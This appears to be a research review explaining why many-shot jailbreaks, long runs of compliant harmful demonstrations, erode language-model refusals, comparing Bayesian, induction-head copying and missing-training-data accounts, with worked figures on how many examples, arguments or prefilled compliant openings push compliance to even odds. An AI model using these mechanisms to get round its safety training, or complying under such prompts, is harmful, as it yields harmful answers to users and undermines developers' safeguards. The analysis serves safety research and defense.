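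The curves were sigmoids in $N^{1-\alpha}$, as predicted. Steering towards the persona moved them left, so fewer examples had the same effect, and steering away moved them right. On held-out data, the correlation between the formula and the model's behaviour, averaged across the five personas, was $r$ = 0.98 for Llama, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For each persona and model, the formula has only four adjustable numbers to describe 725 averages, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the result.

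However, the researchers tested the formula on held-out steering strengths, not held-out numbers of examples. In each round, they left out two or three neighbouring strengths and fitted the formula to the others, at every prompt length from 0 to 128. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that the formula can forecast the effect of 128 examples from the effect of five. Correlation is also a lenient measure here, because many S-shaped curves would score well when behaviour runs from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. The formula also describes averages, so it might do much worse on any single prompt.

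The approach fitted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model just as well ($r$ = 0.98), although that model adopted the personas after only a few examples. It also worked on a task in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative news ($r$ = 0.96). But very strong steering pushed the models towards answering at random, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. None of the tests involved a long harmful answer, which is probably a harder case.

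The formula is also not quite the power law that Anil and colleagues found. With $b=-9.2$, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and no steering, going from 16 to 64 examples divides the negative log-likelihood of the matching answer by about 3.6, and going from 64 to 256 divides it by about 1,300. A power law with no floor would divide it by the same factor both times. The two formulas give similar predictions over part of the range but different predictions for long prompts.

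### A worked example

Those same invented values show what the account implies. Log prior odds of −9.2 mean that the model complies about once in 10,000 responses. With evidence equal to $\sqrt{N}$, the two hypotheses reach even odds when $\sqrt{N}=9.2$, or at about 85 examples. More generally, even odds come at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-(b + a m)}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose the user adds an argument worth +3, and that this counts once, like a shift in the prior. Bigelow and colleagues did not test arguments, so this is an interpretation of their model and not one of their findings. The argument alone raises the probability of compliance from 0.01% to about 0.2%, which would still look like failure in most tests. But the examples now have to supply only 6.2, so even odds come at about 38 examples instead of 85.

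If further safety training instead doubles the original deficit to −18.4, reaching even odds of compliance takes about 339 examples, four times as many as before. The table gives the probability of compliance in all three cases.

| Examples | No argument | Argument worth +3 | Doubled deficit, no argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 1.9% | under 0.001% |
| 32 | 2.8% | 37% | under 0.001% |
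| 64 | 23% | 86% | 0.003% |
| 128 | 89% | 99.4% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8% |

An argument worth +3 has the same effect as nine examples when either is used alone, since $\sqrt{9}=3$. Adding it to a long prompt, however, reduces the number of examples needed by 46, because each further example contributes very little at that point. The same argument can therefore look useless or powerful depending on how many examples the experiment uses.

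A Bayesian would worry about safety training that only lowers the prior. Such training raises $N^*$, the number of examples needed, but accumulating evidence eventually overcomes any fixed deficit in the prior, unless the prompt runs out of room first. Halving $\gamma$, the strength of the evidence, has the same effect on $N^*$ as doubling the deficit, so reducing $\gamma$ doesn't remove the problem either. Only training that stopped the evidence from accumulating would provide a firm limit.

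How much protection a lower prior provides depends on the discount, $\alpha$. If each example counted equally and 85 were still enough to reach even odds, doubling the deficit would raise the requirement to only about 170 examples, rather than 339. A developer who wanted to rely on this calculation would therefore have to measure $\alpha$.

### What further training changes

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tried to determine whether training lowers the prior or weakens the evidence. They suppressed a behaviour by training and then brought it back with examples. They fitted a formula to the resulting curves and checked which of its terms the training had changed.

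Their formula contains a prior $\rho$ for each task, a number $P$ for how probable an example is under that task, and an efficiency $K$ that sets how much a model learns from each example. For two tasks, the log odds after $n$ examples are

$$\log\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_{c'}} + K n \log\frac{P_c}{P_{c'}}.$$

The second term is proportional to $n$, so every example counts equally, unlike in the model of Bigelow and colleagues. A change in $\rho$ means the model has become less inclined to attempt a task. A fall in $P_c$, measured on examples of task $c$ itself, means the model has also become worse at predicting those examples, which Arora and colleagues interpret as a loss of knowledge.

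They pretrained small models on GINC, then trained them further to favour one of its five sources. With supervised fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly towards that source once training passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the prior but left the models' knowledge of the other sources largely intact. With enough fine-tuning, that knowledge declined too.

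DPO had a broader effect, lowering the per-example probabilities for every source, including the favoured one. It also changed the curves so much that every formula fitted them less well, which makes the individual terms harder to interpret. The claim that training changes only the prior is therefore most plausible for light fine-tuning, and the toy experiments contain exceptions to it.

Arora and colleagues tested a realistic case by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They used examples of harmful answers based on HarmBench and others from three of the personality tests. The chat version had a lower prior for the unsafe behaviours, but enough examples still drove its fitted probability for each unsafe task close to 1. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning had reduced the prior without making the behaviour harder to learn from examples, perhaps because tuning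 uses much less computation than pretraining. Anil and colleagues similarly found that more safety training shifted the start of the curve but not its slope.

In the raw curves, the chat version generally learned from examples better than the base version, but not on the HarmBench requests. Safety training might therefore have weakened the effect of harmful examples somewhat after all, though the base version's performance also deteriorated in long prompts, which complicates the comparison.

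A good fit is also weak evidence that a model is performing Bayesian inference. Across seven instruction-tuned models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. In forecasts on GINC fitted to the first 5% of each curve's points, a simplified Bayesian formula with fewer parameters had an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law. But the full formula, which follows more directly from Bayes' rule, had the largest error, at 0.182. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

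A direct test would require knowing a model's prior independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The GINC researchers know the prior because they generated the training text, but nobody knows it for an ordinary chat model, as *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out in a study of personas. Researchers estimate $b$ and $\rho$ for real models from the same curves that these values help to describe. It is easy to assume the conclusion here. For example, *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) states as a theorem that a language model implicitly computes the Bayesian posterior, but the proof only derives what that posterior would be.

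### Does it follow that arguments are weaker?

Nothing in Bayes' rule makes an argument weak evidence. An argument $A$ adds

$$\log\frac{p(A \mid c)}{p(A \mid c')}$$

to the log odds, and this can be as large as you like. If a certain kind of appeal almost always came before compliance in the training text, a single sentence of it could outweigh a hundred examples.

The account implies that arguments are weaker only if, in the text a model learned from, arguments for complying appear almost as often before a refusal as before compliance. This is plausible, since people argue most when they expect a refusal or have just received one. Arguments also come from the user, who can argue with any kind of assistant. A compliant answer under the assistant's tag is an example of the behaviour the model has to predict, and an assistant that refuses would hardly ever produce it. But this explanation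 depends on frequencies in training data, which Xie, Bigelow, Arora and their colleagues did not measure for arguments. Safety training could also change those frequencies. If its data contained many persuasive requests followed by refusals, an argument could even become evidence that a refusal is coming.

The 2025 compliance rates from Meincke and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much arguments shift a model. If a compliance rate stands for the probability of $c$, the expert's endorsement raised GPT-4o mini's log odds by about 5.9 on the drug request, where compliance rose from 5% to 95%. Matching that shift would take about 35 demonstrations in the worked example. On the insult request, the endorsement raised the log odds by only 1.7. Time pressure raised them by about 3.6 on the insult request and 1.3 on the drug request.

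These differences count against treating an argument as a fixed shift in the prior, because such a shift should move the log odds by the same amount for every request. The wording of the prompts also varied between requests, which may explain some of the differences. Still, it seems more natural to treat an argument as evidence whose strength depends on the request than as the equivalent of steering.

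Demonstrations might still have an advantage in how they accumulate as evidence. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse prompts that combine demonstrations with an instruction. In their model, an instruction that applies to the whole prompt counts as one piece of evidence, however often it is repeated, while each new demonstration adds more. But instructions that vary independently from one demonstration to the next can also accumulate. The advantage therefore comes from independence, so ten different arguments could add up in the same way if each provided new information. Tong and colleagues note that this follows from their assumptions about how prompts are generated, not from the network's architecture alone.

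Demonstrations can be redundant too. Tong and colleagues use the pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris as an example. Both pairs fit "capital" and "largest city", so they don't show which city to pair with the United States. In a related experiment, Qwen3 models had to name the sport associated with a country. The 235-billion-parameter model was right 60% of the time with eight examples that clearly identified the rule, and 20% of the time with eight ambiguous ones.

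A single statement can replace many demonstrations if it is specific and reliable. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calculates how many examples a description of a task is worth to an ideal Bayesian. In a simple prediction problem with five unknown numbers, a very specific and fully reliable description is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to some other task, its value falls to about 4.7 examples, and making it more specific barely helps. Examples can restore much of that value by confirming that the description is relevant. After 100 examples, the same doubtful description is worth about another 84.

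A description specifies a task without giving reasons to do it, so these figures do not apply directly to arguments. But a user's argument may also be unreliable. By analogy, a claim that the model has permission to comply might be weak evidence alone and much stronger evidence when demonstrations in the same prompt support it.

Language models don't always weigh statements as an ideal Bayesian would. When Nguyen, Jiang and Kong gave models a very specific description of where a set of numbers came from, every model that answered without reasoning first got less than a third of the value that an ideal Bayesian would get from the description. With reasoning, most came close to the ideal. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found a similar imbalance with simulated coins, where the flips in the prompt outweighed an explicit statement of the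 coin's bias. This is some of the best evidence that models favour examples over statements. However, flips can directly confirm or contradict a statement about a coin's bias, whereas many arguments for complying with a request concern permission or purpose.

Research on persuasion gives less reason to think that models discount what people tell them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that persuasion shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs in 72.7% of cases when the persuader supplied relevant information. The effect on Claude 4 Sonnet was much weaker. Changes in the models' behaviour depended little on the persuasion technique and did not always match changes in their stated beliefs. This mismatch is a problem for the Bayesian account, which uses a single probability to represent both belief and behaviour.

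Models may also combine arguments differently than Bayes' rule requires. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports an experiment in which models decided whether to convict a defendant. The beliefs of larger models correlated moderately with Bayesian predictions, but the order of the evidence mattered when it should not have. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply. If models treat reasons for complying in the same way, adding a weak argument to a strong one could make compliance less likely. Adding arguments would then be less dependable than adding examples.

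On this account, demonstrations should be more consistent than arguments, even if a good argument is just as strong. The total from a hundred independent examples varies relatively little because weak examples tend to balance strong ones, which can't happen with a single argument. If each example's contribution has a standard deviation as large as its mean, the total for a hundred has a standard deviation of only 10% of its mean. Examples that share a topic or an author would vary together, which would reduce the benefit. Bigelow and colleagues fitted only averages, so their results don't show how large the benefit is.

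The account can also fit the conflicting comparisons between demonstrations and persuasion. If an argument is worth +6 in the worked example, it gives a 3.9% chance of compliance, compared with 0.9% for twenty demonstrations and 89% for 128. Persuasion would then be more effective than twenty demonstrations, as it was on small open models in 2026, and less effective than 128, as it was on Claude 2.0. But an argument worth +12 would be more effective than both, and one worth +1 would be less effective than both, so the match supports the account only if researchers measure the argument's value separately.

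Researchers could test whether this view extends to arguments by measuring how far an argument alone moves the log odds, using that to predict how many fewer demonstrations a prompt should need, and then testing prompts that contain both. Bigelow and colleagues ran the equivalent test for steering, but not for arguments. The formula's predictions of the crossover point correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

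## The view that the model copies the pattern in front of it

A simpler explanation is that the model continues the pattern in its prompt without inferring anything about who is speaking. Language models contain circuits that match the current text to something earlier in the prompt and continue it in the same way. These circuits form early in pretraining, long before a model learns to refuse anything, and they don't check whether a pattern is a good one to continue. On this view, a model that has just read a hundred compliant answers produces another one because it is copying them.

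### How an induction head works

The induction head is the best understood of these circuits. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies it in transformers, the type of network behind chat models. A transformer processes text in layers, each containing several attention heads. At each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings in information mostly from those with the highest weights.

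Take the sequence "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers work together to predict the next word:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head compares the current token with this stored information at every earlier position. The match is at "sat", so most of the head's attention goes there.
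3. The induction head copies "sat" to the current position, which makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead it to write "on", and they repeat through the rest of the sentence. The rule works for any tokens, and Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated strings of random tokens.

Copying an earlier pattern can also make predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. When induction heads formed during training, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

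In models of many sizes, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which is perhaps the first 1–2% of a large model's training. The models became much better at using context over the same period. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the negative log-likelihood was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training.

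The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement is strong only for small models. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all the benefit of context. For larger models, of up to 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a removal experiment on models of intermediate size. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. However, synthetic sequences are a favourable test for the induction-head explanation, because a model can't fall back on its knowledge of language.

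Literal copying can't explain how a model answers a new harmful request, because the answer isn't in the prompt. The copying view has to include looser matching, and Olsson and colleagues found examples of this in their largest model. One induction head matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on lines of text that each followed one of four templates, with a different number labelling each template. For "January bird", the head gave most weight to "April fish", which fits the same template, rather than "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right places. A head like this could in principle match a new harmful request to earlier ones and promote the kind of response that followed them, but Olsson and colleagues didn't test that.

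### From copying to a power law

The copying view would also have to explain why the effect of examples grows smoothly as more are added. Anil and colleagues worked out two ways a simplified model with one induction-like head could produce a power law.

In the simplified model, early layers condense each example into a single vector, $v_i$. One head then gives all $n$ examples equal weight and averages them:

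$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i.$$

The later layers see the examples only through this average. With few examples, it varies a lot depending on which ones the prompt happens to contain. With many, it settles near the average for all possible examples. Small errors in opposite directions cancel out in expectation, so what remains depends on the variance of $h_n$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For large $n$, the expected success rate is therefore approximately

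$$\mathbb{E}[f_n] \approx f_\infty + \frac{c}{n},$$

where $f_\infty$ is the rate with unlimited examples and $c$ is a constant, negative if success rises with $n$.

The other mechanism involves the special token that marks the start of a text, which always receives some attention. If it receives as much as one example does, its share with $n$ examples is $1/(n+1)$, or about 17% with five examples and 0.4% with 256. The examples' combined share therefore approaches 100% as $n$ grows, again with a shortfall roughly proportional to $1/n$.

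This second mechanism suggests a way to tell copying from Bayesian inference. A hundred copies of one example give an ideal reasoner no more evidence than a single copy, but they would still draw attention away from the start token. If exact repeats worked nearly as well as new examples, that would be evidence for copying.

The derivation shows that copying can produce a power law, but it doesn't establish that copying produced this one. Both mechanisms give an exponent of −1 for models of any size, while in the experiments the exponent was larger for larger models. The success rates don't fit well either. In the main experiment on deception requests, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 37% of the time with 64 examples, 51% with 128 and 73% with 205. If the shortfall were proportional to $1/n$, doubling the examples from 64 to 128 would have halved it. The success rate would then have a limit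 of about 66% and would be only about 57% with 205 examples. The formula is an approximation for long prompts, so perhaps even 205 examples are too few for it to apply. Anil and colleagues left testing the mechanisms to future work.

### Which parts of an example matter

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that wrong answers in a prompt's examples often did little damage, though they should do a lot if models copy answers from similar examples. The researchers gave six models, the largest of which was the base version of GPT-3, 16 examples of a task such as classifying the sentiment of a text. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points.

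Other features of the examples mattered more. When the models had to produce the label directly, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the right set. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Showing only the texts or only the labels was usually no better than giving no examples. In the most extreme case, a model kept 95% of the benefit when the examples paired random sentences with random labels, although that model had been specially trained to learn from examples.

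The models picked up the layout of the examples and the set of possible answers even when the answers were wrong, which fits one version of the copying view. The results don't fit the version in which an attention head simply copies the label of the most similar example, because that head would have reproduced the errors.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports much larger effects from wrong labels. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J, an open base model, scored up to 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Across 17 datasets, each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points on average, which would add up to about 31 points if every label were wrong. Wrong labels had almost no effect on some datasets, but the model could often barely do those tasks even with correct labels.

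Part of the disagreement comes from comparing random labels with labels that are always wrong. In a task with two labels, random labels are right half the time, so they do less damage. But Min and colleagues also tested labels that were always wrong and usually found only small losses, though GPT-J dropped nearly 10% on classification. Datasets and scoring methods explain some of the remaining disagreement. One method that Min and colleagues used scores how well each label predicts the text instead of the reverse, which makes it less sensitive to wrong labels.

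*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* also describes an experiment with arbitrary labels, such as letters in place of "positive" and "negative". Models did better with letters assigned consistently than with ordinary labels assigned at random, so they must have learned something about which texts go with which labels, and not just the layout and the list of options. Wrong labels reduced performance less when the prompt described the task in more detail, so an instruction can partly replace examples.

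We can learn little from either study about long prompts full of harmful answers. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples, while Claude 2.0 was still becoming more compliant after 128. It probably takes only a few examples to identify a familiar task but many more to overcome a trained refusal. Both studies also used only classification and multiple-choice tasks, so they don't show whether the format or the content of a compliant answer carries over. Later experiments test this directly.

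### Inside a model that copies errors

In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt looked for the parts of a network that copy wrong answers. They gave 11 models up to 40 examples in which a fixed rule swapped the labels, such as labeling every positive review "negative". With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct labels. On tasks with more than two labels, its choices increasingly followed the swap, so it was adopting the false pattern, not just getting confused.

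To find out where this happened, the researchers read off a prediction after each layer, as though the network ended there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with true and false examples. It then diverged sharply, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on nearly every dataset and between layers 13 and 17 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Switching off everything after layer 16 in GPT-J raised its accuracy with false examples from 37% to 48% and lowered its accuracy with true ones by less than two points. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers worked almost as well.

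The paper traces part of the effect to "false induction heads". When the model has to label a new text, these heads attend to the labels of earlier texts of the same class and make those labels more likely, even if they are wrong. Removing five of them from GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with true examples and prompts with false ones. Removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose the five on a separate toy dataset, so the result doesn't come from choosing heads to fit the 14 test datasets.

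This is the best causal evidence for copying in ordinary language tasks. But removing the heads left more than half the gap, and it closed just 15% of the gap when only half the labels were wrong. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the components responsible, or that setting a head's output to zero disrupts the network in other ways.

The models in that study often had some idea of the right answer before they saw any examples. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used tasks where models couldn't know the answer without the examples, such as working out which arithmetic operation the examples follow. They then made one example follow a different rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points and by as much as 58, and it still fell when the other seven of eight examples were correct. When the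 false example turned a correct answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the false rule 81% of the time.

The position of the false example also affected how much damage it did. This fits poorly with the view that models weigh examples as evidence, because a good reasoner who allowed for occasional mistakes would usually side with the seven correct examples, wherever the false one appeared. The effect is easier to explain if some attention heads attend too much to particular positions and pass on whatever is there.

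Jiao and colleagues found signs of both rules in the early and middle layers, but the models settled on an answer only in the late ones. They identified two groups of heads that contributed to the errors. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to certain positions and change their output sharply when the example there is false. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, shift their support from the correct rule to the false one. Masking five to ten heads of either kind improved performance by up to about 11% in relative terms. The gain for Qwen3-4B never exceeded 2%, so these heads are only part of the explanation.

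A single false example could have such a large effect because the models had no other basis for an answer. Safety training gives a model a strong default on harmful requests, and five examples had no visible effect on Claude 2.0. Copying may therefore be much harder to trigger when a model has a settled response than when it has none.

### Recognizing a task and learning it

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish between examples showing which labels are possible, such as "positive" or "negative", and examples showing which label goes with which text. They scored each attention head by how strongly its output pointed towards the possible labels in general, and by how well it favoured the correct label over the others.

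They then removed the top 3% of heads for each job from Llama 3 8B and tested it on seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, accuracy dropped by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. Induction heads were associated mainly with recognition. The top 10% of them ranked around the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning.

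This may explain why wrong labels hurt performance so little in the experiments by Min and colleagues. Even random labels show a model what the possible answers are, and it can then use what it learned in pretraining to choose between them. With harmful requests, compliant examples would similarly show the model that an answer comes next instead of a refusal, and the model would supply the content from its own knowledge.

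But that comparison relies on tasks with one-word answers. Yang and colleagues also had models write short film reviews with a given sentiment, which is closer to answering a harmful request at length. They recorded the outputs of each group of heads on prompts with examples, then added them to the model's activations on prompts without examples. Adding the learning heads' outputs improved the reviews more than adding the recognition heads' outputs, the reverse of the result on classification. Induction heads may therefore matter less for long answers.

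Models can also learn from examples with much less copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that suppresses copying. Accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences fell by 66% with one version of the method and 89% with another, but the more abstract kinds of in-context learning still emerged. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes in-context learning to function-vector heads, a group largely separate from induction heads. Literal copying is probably a smaller part of the process than the early work on induction heads suggested.

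### Compliance as copying

Of the studies in this section, only Anil and colleagues' involved behaviour that safety training had targeted. Halawi and colleagues included three instruction-tuned models, and Jiao and colleagues also tested some, but the tasks were harmless. None of the experiments that removed attention heads measured whether a model refused. Applying their results to refusals is an extrapolation, and the case that copying explains why refusals fail rests mostly on how well it fits the behaviour of models like Claude 2.0.

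Copying would naturally explain why examples might succeed where arguments fail. An argument relies on premises that a model can learn not to accept. The model may treat a claim that an expert approved the request as unverified, or treat a good reason for one request as irrelevant to another. A demonstration makes no such claim, and an induction head has no step at which a counterargument could change the match. More examples also give the head more to match, so repetition should help even without a new reason to comply.

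Examples don't always work, because other parts of the network contribute to the same prediction. A short written warning cancelled nearly all the effect of 205 demonstrations on Claude 2.0. Copying can't be the only way to change a model's behaviour, because persuasion raised compliance substantially in several studies even though an argument contains no compliant answer to copy. Copying can explain why examples work, but comparing them with arguments also requires explaining how models respond to reasons.

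The copying view has the most trouble explaining why compliance transfers to requests unlike the examples. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it examples from other categories of harm. Examples about discrimination alone failed, as expected if the head needs a close match. But examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. For most other categories, leaving out the matching examples made the prompt less effective, although adding more of the remaining ones still helped.

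Looser matching could account for this, since a varied set is more likely to contain something similar to the new request. But whether copying remains a distinct explanation depends on what counts as similar. If two requests match because they share a topic or phrasing, copying is distinct, and researchers can test it by changing those features. If they match because the model would normally refuse both, the head is using a much more abstract representation, in which the pattern is "the assistant answers requests like this". Copying is then hard to tell apart from inferring that the speaker is someone who complies, and the induction head may just be part of how the network makes that inference.

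## The view that safety training left examples out

The inference and copying views explain why examples influence a model, but not why safety training fails to prevent this influence. One possible reason is that developers trained models to refuse harmful requests and pleas, but rarely trained them to refuse after a run of compliant answers. This explains the weakness only if the training data lack such cases and refusal doesn't generalize to them from the prompts the data do contain. The explanation is more plausible if training also gives a model little reason to doubt text that appears under the assistant's tag.

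### What the training data contain

Most companies keep their safety data private, so open models are the best place to check. *Olmo 3* lists three safety datasets for its chat models: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Together they supply 110,295 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning prompts, or about 5%, and about 10% of the prompts for preference training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists the same three for an earlier family of open models, where they make up about 12% of the fine-tuning prompts. Some of these prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and are included so that the model doesn't learn to refuse too much.

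The datasets include appeals to the model. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, searched real chat logs for tactics that users had tried for getting around refusals, and used those tactics to rewrite harmful requests. Some of the tactics are appeals, such as blaming the model for not complying. The Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 tables count prompts by dataset, not by tactic, so it's unclear how many prompts contain an argument.

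Long runs of examples are harder to find in safety training data. WildJailbreak's tactics came only from single-turn conversations, and *WildGuard* (2024) describes its training data as 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 pairs of one prompt and one response. A few of these prompts may contain examples, since a user can paste them into a single message, but neither recipe lists a dataset that teaches a model to refuse after dozens of compliant answers.

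The Olmo 3 training data that most resembles prompts full of demonstrations is a set of 10,000 multi-turn conversations, which the developers added only for preference training. In half of them, the earlier turns are separate questions on a related topic, or paraphrases of the final question, each with its own answer. However, the preferred final response is the one from the stronger of two models, so this training mostly rewards better answers and doesn't specifically teach the model to refuse.

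Some of the data may even make a model less likely to refuse. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found several samples in the Olmo 3 data that train a model to comply with unsafe requests.

Llama 3 is the exception, because its safety training included unsafe demonstrations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta fine-tuned its models on examples of safe behaviour after such demonstrations, and that this neutralized even prompts containing 256 of them. The evidence comes from Meta's internal tests, which outsiders can't reproduce, and the published results are for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters.

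Yet Ackerman and Panickssery found the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 highly susceptible to prompts with 48 examples. Meta used different mixes of safety data for different model sizes and found that small models needed proportionally more of it, so the 8-billion-parameter model may have had too little practice. If it had enough, missing data can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether refusing carries over

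A gap in the safety training data matters only if the model doesn't generalize to the missing cases. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that models often don't. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand and act on a prompt unlike any it learned to refuse. They call this mismatched generalization. One of their examples is a request written in a text encoding that the model learned in pretraining.

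They proposed a second cause, competing objectives: training to be helpful or to continue text naturally conflicts with training to refuse. Arguments seem to fit this cause better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies claims about a request's purpose as competing objectives. Demonstrations could fit either cause, because a long run of harmful answers is unlike ordinary safety data, and refusing after it breaks a strong pattern, which pretraining discourages. Adding the missing data should fix a mismatch but would leave competing objectives in conflict.

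Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3, and their prompts succeeded on over 96% of the requests. But the simulated attacker could not alter the message history, so they did not test demonstrations placed in earlier turns. Applying their explanation to hundreds of examples is therefore an extrapolation. Even for prompts that researchers have tested, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls mismatched generalization a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific causes remain poorly understood.

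Other evidence suggests that refusing carries over partially to cases the training did not cover. Meta found that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages, although some languages benefited from data in others. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that training on either plainly worded or disguised harmful requests improved refusals of the other kind, and that training on both worked best. Claude 2.0 evidently also kept refusing when it was shown only five examples.

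A model might also have learned to refuse without applying what it learned. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, added one sentence to the system message of Qwen3-4B, telling it not to answer questions that violate regulations. With no further training, the model's average safety score rose from 66% to 78%, though its refusal rate on harmless requests also rose, from 6% to 13%. The short warning that protected Claude 2.0 from 205 demonstrations may have worked similarly. A model that had never learned to refuse in these situations would probably gain much less from a reminder.

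### Training that reaches only the first few words

Safety training can also be narrow in that it mostly affects the opening of a response, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model without safety training can therefore appear safe if it is made to begin with a refusal.

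To see what training had changed, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer $y$ to each request $x$ and compared the two versions' predictions at each position $k$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the chat and base versions assign the same probabilities to the next token, and grows the more those probabilities differ. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. As the researchers supplied more of the harmful answer's opening tokens, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

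Qi and colleagues attribute this to missing training examples. People who write fine-tuning examples don't naturally write ones that begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can rarely penalize what follows one.

The same reasoning partly applies to demonstrations, because a model that refuses consistently won't produce a long history of harmful answers by itself. But developers choose the prompts for reinforcement learning, so they could easily include such a history.

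The link between this finding and demonstrations is less direct than it looks. Demonstrations come before the response, and the model still has to write its own opening, where safety training is strongest. Roughly,

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{compliant opening}).$$

Suppose safety training has reduced the chance of a compliant opening to 0.1%, but a harmful answer still follows such an opening 90% of the time. The probability of a harmful answer is then 0.09%. If examples raise the chance of a compliant opening to 50%, that probability becomes 45%. If training had also reduced the chance of a harmful answer following a compliant opening to 10%, the same examples would get a harmful answer only 5% of the time.

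Shallow training therefore makes any successful prompt more damaging, but an argument that raised the chance of a compliant opening to 50% would work as well as examples that did the same. The finding about the first few tokens doesn't explain why examples would change the opening more reliably than arguments do.

Safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with preference training in stages. Across three models, staged training suppressed harmful answers about three times as much in total, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens. The models trained in stages also resisted harmful openings better.

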